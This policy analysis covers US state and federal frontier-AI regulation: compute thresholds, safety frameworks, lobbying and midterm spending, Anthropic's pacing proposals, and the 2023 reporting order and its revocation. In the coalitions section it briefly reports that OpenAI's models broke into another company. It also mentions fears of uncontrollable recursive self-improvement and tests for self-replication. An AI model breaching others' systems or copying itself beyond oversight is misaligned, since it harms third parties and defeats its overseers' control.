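| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
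| HB 286, Utah (failed) | At least 10^26 | None | At least $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress (introduced July 2026) | Over 10^26 | At least $1 billion over three years for "large" developers, $10 billion for "very large" ones | Over $50 million and over $5 billion respectively, over the same period |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | At least 10^26, set by decree | None | None |

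Adding a minimum training cost to a compute threshold can exempt models that the threshold alone would cover. SB 1047 set that minimum at $100 million, which would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at the prices Heim and Koessler use, so the bill would have exempted some models above its compute threshold. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which would have widened the exemption.

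New York revised the criteria that trigger its RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the original text combined the compute threshold with a cost test. According to JD Supra, that text also covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's output) if they cost more than $5 million. CSIS traces this clause to concern about DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, and thinks legislators dropped it because they realized a developer might build a small, dangerous model by some other method. The revenue test that now defines a large developer is identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

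### How many models cross the thresholds

In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research institute Epoch AI to count three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The three largest all date from 2025, so the count probably misses newer models whose developers have disclosed too little.

Such counts involve a lot of guesswork. An Epoch AI list, whose latest entries are from mid-2025, contains 33 models that the institute believes reached 10^25, but only nine have what it calls high-precision estimates, and eight have no figure. Another 22 models might belong on the list. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the US threshold, but CSIS counts it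 as above. A compute-reporting rule would settle such questions, at least for the authority that received the reports.

Forecasters expected the number of models above the compute thresholds to grow quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and warned that this growth could strain regulators. But after Illinois passed its law in 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still counted only "a handful" above 10^26 in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

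Secrecy may explain part of the gap between the forecast and the count, but developers have also improved their models through more efficient training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy investment in such methods and reports that Grok 4, pretrained on more data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If progress continues to come from efficiency, a fixed compute threshold could miss more of the models that legislators want to cover.

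### How companies' promises became legal duties

Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at the White House to test their models for serious dangers before release and to report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework before the end of that year. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which twenty companies have signed, made such frameworks a common expectation and included a pledge to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. In 2025 Anthropic proposed that legislators require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices.

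State legislators then made the promise binding. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework.

Voluntary commitments help a bill's sponsor by showing that a duty is workable. A company that already publishes a framework can't easily argue that writing one is impossible. Representative Doug Fiefia's supporters used this argument in Utah. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* noted that most AI companies had already promised to create safety plans, but that Utah did not require them.

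Several states made it law that companies must publish a plan, but the more costly promise to hold back a product remained voluntary. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing high-risk models, similar to what the Seoul signatories had pledged, but the final text omits the ban. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, but CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled it to do so.

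Leading AI developers have kept their safety commitments unevenly, which qualifies CSIS's description of the successful laws as mirroring industry practice. One tracker CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and every other leading developer a C or worse. SaferAI scored the best company's risk management at 34 percent. A law that copies the commitments may therefore require little change from the most careful developer but a good deal from its competitors.

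### Whether compute is a good guide to danger

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that crossing a threshold should require a company to notify the authorities and examine the model, and that the results should largely determine which safeguards are needed. EU law similarly requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute alone.

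Hooker doubts that the filter selects the right models. Better data and training methods have let small models overtake much larger ones. Aya 23 has 8 billion parameters, only 4.5 percent as many as the older BLOOM, yet easily outperforms it. Hooker also objects that the rules do not specify how to count operations, which gives companies room to manipulate the count.

The Aya example shows that a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. It is weaker evidence against using a threshold at any given time, because the two models come from different years and both fall far below the EU and US thresholds. Regulators need to know whether a year's largest training runs tend to produce that year's most capable models. Grok 4's disappointing results suggest that compute predicts capability only loosely, even within one generation.

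Heim and Koessler reply that, with any given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. They expect the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually as methods improve, which would give regulators time to respond.

### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers also use compute after pretraining, the main training run. They fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and measuring every modified version again would have been burdensome. But they acknowledged that changes made after pretraining could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

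Lawmakers mostly chose the broader count. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning, and the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act also include reinforcement learning. That choice now looks sensible because developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

None of these definitions counts inference, the compute a model uses to answer a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that a developer could match the abilities of a model above the threshold by letting one below it work much longer on each problem. A threshold that included inference would be hard to apply, because the same model would be covered for one use and exempt for another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation also lets developers obtain similar abilities with less training.

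This substitution has limits. Ord notes that a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times as much for each answer. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) add in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that when two models use the same amount of compute per answer, the one with more training compute tends to do better. These points support using a threshold to find the leading developers, but they don't justify treating every model below it as safe. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that it could create "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

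### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a fixed share of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. Weil and colleagues would rather have a competent agency review the threshold at regular intervals, within limits set by the legislature. They note that the final draft of SB 1047 provided for no updates beyond an inflation adjustment. They explain that legislators resist granting such powers because companies want predictable rules, agencies may lack expertise, and a future official might extend the law to products nobody meant to cover.

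An agency can have reason to move a threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler explain that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips, or evidence that models above it are harmless, are reasons to raise it. The EU's AI Act gives officials flexibility only downward, by letting them designate a dangerous model that falls below 10^25. A draft of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to approve any extension of the law to them, and the final law omits this provision.

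The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes the opposite approach to the EU. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and requires a review at least every two years. If the bill passed in this form, the administration could exempt developers by regulation, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover smaller models. Weakening the rules this way would therefore face fewer veto points than strengthening them.

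Revenue tests protect startups and universities from heavy duties, but a company's sales are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticized an earlier federal draft because a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without owing any duties. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by applying its basic duties to any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The heavier duties depend partly on how much a developer spends on AI development. A supporter quoted in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* said this would let smaller innovators build new technologies without "unnecessary federal red tape".

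Capability tests would track danger more closely than compute or revenue, but a regulator cannot use them to decide which unfinished models to examine. State laws put these tests in the safety framework instead. Illinois, for example, requires each large developer to define the capability level at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so the legislature chooses which companies must assess their models but leaves the risk threshold to them.

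### Did moderate drafting decide which bills passed?

CSIS's finding that heavy proposals failed and moderate ones passed rests on few cases. Only one of the six state bills it compared, SB 1047, had been defeated by June 2026. That bill would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The other evidence is mainly clauses that legislators removed from other bills, such as New York's ban on releasing high-risk models. A light bill in Massachusetts still hadn't passed.

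The legislatures of California and New York both passed stricter bills, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but the governors kept them from becoming law in that form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul criticized the RAISE Act for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it only after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it into line with SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the first successful text became the standard for later bills. That would partly explain why moderate texts spread.

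Utah and Illinois offer a harder test of the finding. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used nearly the same thresholds as California's law and required no outside audit, although it added a child protection plan for chatbots. It died on March 6, 2026, according to BillTrack50. Illinois passed a bill that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. If moderation were decisive, Utah's bill should have had the better chance.

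Politics and timing fit the difference between Utah and Illinois better. Republicans control Utah's legislature, and the Trump administration was opposing state AI laws, while Democrats govern Illinois. Utah's bill also died before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Illinois legislators approved theirs afterwards. Because the two states differ in both party and timing, we can't tell how much each mattered.

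Drafting still affected what Illinois could pass. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. They clarified who could be an auditor, specified what an audit should cover, protected confidential information, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, and need not test the model independently. A mandatory audit therefore passed, but in a narrow form and with a long delay. This only partly tests whether companies can block rules they dislike, because Anthropic's request for changes does not show that the industry opposed the audit itself.

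California provides the best evidence that drafting matters. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Governor Newsom vetoed the first but signed the second, which was much less demanding, a year later. The comparison is imperfect because Newsom had by then also received the expert report he commissioned, and the federal government had become less interested in regulating AI. Still, it suggests that a moderate bill can win over a governor who is open to some kind of rule. Utah's bill shows that moderation may not be enough where the politics are less favorable.

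## Companies, campaign groups and voters

Kingdon placed interest groups and parties in the politics stream, but said less about why the same groups keep opposing each other from one policy window to the next. The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier introduced in 1988, addresses this by describing policymaking as a contest, usually lasting a decade or more, between coalitions of officials, companies, campaigners and researchers. Members of a coalition share beliefs about how serious a problem is and who should deal with it. They compromise on details, such as the size of a threshold, much more readily than on those beliefs.

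### Coalitions and their splits

Three loose coalitions compete to shape US policy on frontier AI. The safety coalition wants to let development continue but require the largest developers to disclose their practices, test their models or submit to audits. It includes Anthropic, the campaign group Public First, and state legislators such as Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener. The light-touch coalition wants a few federal rules that override state laws. Its members include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A populist coalition around Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI through one bill and new data centers through another.

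Safety campaigners and populists are uneasy allies. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls catastrophic risk "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, since labor and environmental groups have many more supporters and will put their own concerns first. A town can reject a data center over electricity bills without calling for tests of whether AI models could help someone make bioweapons.

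Both parties are divided too. Trump opposes strong regulation, yet Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that the light-touch coalition's money had reached 15 Democratic primaries by September. Some disputes are over which committees handle AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

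### How the companies changed position

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. That July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate. But when California's legislature considered a binding bill in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after lawmakers amended it.

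The gap widened after Trump returned to office. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that federal requirements be voluntary, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. In June the US Chamber of Commerce endorsed a ten-year ban on state AI laws on behalf of hundreds of businesses (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). In September Meta set up a super PAC to fight state AI bills.

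In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules that went beyond transparency. Its new framework would require outsiders to test frontier models and let an agency block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei said that the risks had earlier been too unclear for precise rules and that Mythos had changed this.

On September 9, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* gives the title of his essay as "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act." Lehane had helped found Leading the Future, the main super PAC of the coalition favoring light-touch regulation.

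The trade associations changed their positions least. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but the governor signed it.

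Sabatier's framework fits Anthropic and CCIA fairly well, since each kept its basic aim and changed only how much it asked for. It fits OpenAI badly. A company that treats regulation as strategy can change sides much faster than a coalition built on belief. OpenAI's leaders favored licensing when Congress was alarmed, voluntary rules when a deregulating president took office, and mandatory rules after OpenAI's own models had broken into another company.

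### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. Senior figures also signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

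The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

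Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a slower race. A government can change that only if it can verify who is training what, so pacing would need something like a compute-reporting rule. The signatories kept their request vague, however.

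OpenAI supported the letter as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach was not the only cause of such statements, as Anthropic had called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported at the time.

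### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei made his own call for a slowdown in September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On November 30 he added an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives its five elements in detail:

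- Developers would assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before general release. They would also publish serious incidents.
- A government body or approved outsiders would test models and audit developers, and officials could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
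- After a large jump in capability, developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials could stop their training or deployment.

Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the regulations.

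Anthropic adopted parts of Amodei's proposal itself. It delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January 2027 and began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable successors. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, perhaps because competitors would not be waiting too.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan but doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that treats them as paperwork. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one as its own policy. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Casar wants to go much further and ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

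### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has a less flattering explanation for Anthropic's proposals, which is regulatory capture, where an industry or its largest firms bend regulation to their own benefit. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes him attacking, in August 2026, a federal testing body that he said Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both wanted. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licenses.

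The economic argument is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If lawyers, audits and reports cost every covered developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10 percent for one with $100 million. Malone News compares the AI companies to Chicago's large meatpackers, which had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 the meatpackers got Congress to keep taxpayers paying for the inspectors and to extend the requirements to smaller competitors.

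Supporters of the rules reply that small firms are exempt. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with sales of $100 million would normally be exempt. This protects startups, but not a well-funded challenger that exceeds the spending threshold before it has many customers. It also doesn't settle who will do the evaluating. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the evaluator METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

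Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Brennan and colleagues warned that a federal law with basic disclosure duties could displace stricter state laws. They cited Washington State's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and relied on optional audits. CCIA's campaign for a single national standard fits this pattern better than Amodei's plan, which would leave stricter state laws in place.

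A company's behavior in negotiations is better evidence of its motives than its public support for regulation, which could come from either self-interest or concern about AI. A company that wanted to burden rivals would try to narrow the exemptions and would resist duties that fall hardest on the market leader. Amodei's waiting period is such a duty, at least on paper, because it would delay whoever had the strongest model and give competitors time to catch up. If lobbying records and draft amendments showed Anthropic quietly giving it up in exchange for other terms, that would considerably strengthen the case that the company supports regulation to burden rivals.

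After a law takes effect, researchers could check whether developers hold their revenue just below $500 million, or whether challengers stop training large models once the duties apply to them. With so few covered companies, the results would be suggestive at best. Both readings may be partly true. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between principled and self-interested supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported state bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle and bootleggers profited from them.

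### Money in the midterms

OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported spending about $24 million in 2024, though it lobbies on many issues besides AI.

Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Public First's network raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to federal records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety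 Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results as they stood with two races undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

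Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading, because many of its candidates held safe seats. In South Carolina's competitive Senate race, it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost. Bores lost his New York primary in June, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The attack on Bores also mobilized pro-safety donors, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested.

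The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then supported state AI regulation. It also backed Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Such spending may still buy access, which is more useful to a group that wants to block a bill than to one that needs to pass it. Public First, on the safety side, was also embarrassed when Transformer reported that the group had hidden its support for a Colorado Democrat by spending through a Latino-focused PAC.

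### What voters said and what the election changed

Pollsters got very different answers about AI depending on how they asked. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* collects several of the results, and The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN's results.

| Poll | What it asked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1 percent chose AI and data centers | Cato Institute |
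| Gallup | Importance of 11 issues | AI and data centers came 10th | Cato Institute |
| CNN exit poll | Top concern | Six other issues made up the full 100 percent | The Blaze |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 55 percent agreed in Ohio, 57 in Texas, 53 in Mississippi | Cato Institute |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI will do society more harm than good | Two-thirds expected more harm | NDTV Profit |

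A voter can call AI a major factor and still rank it below every other issue. Voters also readily call issues major factors, since roughly nine in ten said this of corruption and of the cost of living in the CBS News (2026) exit poll. CNN's figures suggest that AI was not among the answers voters could choose, so those figures can't show how it ranked. Pollsters also asked about "AI and data centers" together, which mixed fear of dangerous models with anger about electricity bills. Voters opposed data center development in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), but 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio.

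Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and the polls support him. Many winning Democrats nevertheless took the result as a mandate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Casar calling it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". In Kingdon's theory, how politicians interpret an election matters more than what pollsters find.

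Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, where a frontier AI bill no longer has to get past a Republican governor or chamber.

Passing a law through Congress is harder, because Senate Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim expects them to find those votes and pass a law with mandatory testing in early 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted and all the Democrats were in favor.

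## The 2023 US reporting order and its revocation

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. This did not require 60 votes in the Senate. The reporting requirement, in section 4.2, was the first US federal compute-reporting rule and lasted less than 15 months. The order also dealt with many other subjects, including the use of AI in schools, hiring and housing.

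### What developers had to report

Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. They would come from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Each company had to report:

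- its current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. By its wording, the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had run none would have had no results to share.

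Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order set provisional thresholds, which the secretary could raise or lower.

| Subject of the report | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | Over 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Over 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

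The threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of the general threshold. Developers train these models on sequences such as DNA, usually with far less compute than a leading chatbot requires. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

A cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. It would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a reportable model at its theoretical top speed, and about 29 days at 40 percent of that speed. An owner of 20,000 such chips would not have to report their cluster, but could still train a reportable model in about 145 days at 40 percent of top speed. The government could therefore use the cluster reports to identify who could train a very large model quickly, and the model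 reports to identify who was actually training one.

A separate provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' computers. The provision was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Why Biden used a defense law

The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can meet the needs of national defense. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted that presidents routinely used the act. Trump had used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to restrict medical exports and increase production of essential supplies. Roll Call also described Biden's order as codifying the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made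 at the White House that July. Biden therefore had a policy option that companies had already partly accepted and a statute that let him act on it without Congress.

Congress offered no quick alternative. Republicans controlled the House, and Thune and Klobuchar did not introduce their bill until November. A later Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but Congress did not pass it.

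Because the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Commerce Department had to justify the reports as a matter of defense supply. In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software increasingly relied on AI, so the government needed to know whether enough companies were building advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. Its last point was that enemies might use the models to develop weapons. Some Republicans in Congress considered this a flawed use of the act, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* Section 4.2 also covered only information, so the department could not use it to stop the release of a model that a report showed to be dangerous.

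### What the government received

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. That October, the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The reporting duty therefore had some effect before Trump revoked it.

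The public knows little about what companies reported. The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said that the model threshold was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use". Most of the information about models above the threshold must therefore have concerned plans. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such reports unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense. Holmes requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act in July 2024 (*AI disclosures*, 2024). Without the reports, outsiders can't judge whether they contained anything that the companies had not already announced.

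### The proposed quarterly rule

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. In its September 9, 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the January survey a pilot and proposed a permanent system.

Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any above-threshold training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. For example, a notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop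 sending notices.

The bureau estimated that complying would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. Hooker had complained that such rules left open how to count compute. The proposal settled one detail by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It also raised the connection speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey.

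The comment period closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Biden's officials published no final rule before leaving office, and Trump's first-day freeze on new regulations paused the proposal. The bureau does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the new administration could leave it unfinished.

### The revocation

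Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous" and said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In its place they promised AI development based on free speech and human flourishing, but they did not propose another way to collect reports.

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order revoking 78 executive actions. The list in the Federal Register (2025) identifies Executive Order 14110 only by number, date and title. Trump's order opens by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. He ended the reporting duty without making any public argument about compute reporting. The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas also fits the fairness and civil rights provisions of Biden's order better than its request for data on training runs. Because Biden had put both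 in one order, Trump could revoke them together.

The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. Trump told two White House councils to review those actions, and on January 23 he signed a second order, this one devoted to AI (Federal Register, 2025). It required his advisers to write an action plan and to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, looking for any that conflicted with the aim of strengthening America's "global AI dominance".

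### What ended and what survived

Americans for Responsible Innovation judged that week that the revocation had limited immediate impact because agencies had already finished many of the projects Biden had ordered. The effect on each project depended on how far it had progressed and what legal authority it had.

| Part of the policy | Position after January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports on models, tests and clusters | Ended at once |
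| Proposed quarterly reporting rule | Frozen, with no final version |
| Proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud companies | Frozen, with no final version |
| Guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | In place, but Trump ordered a revision within 60 days |
| NIST guidance already published | Still available |
| Pilot program giving researchers computing power | Without its founding order, but scheduled to run until January 2026 |
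| AI Safety Institute | Survived, renamed CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued, later renegotiated |

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced a day after the order, survived the revocation because the administration had created it within NIST under the Commerce Department's existing powers rather than the order. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had backed a law to make it permanent.

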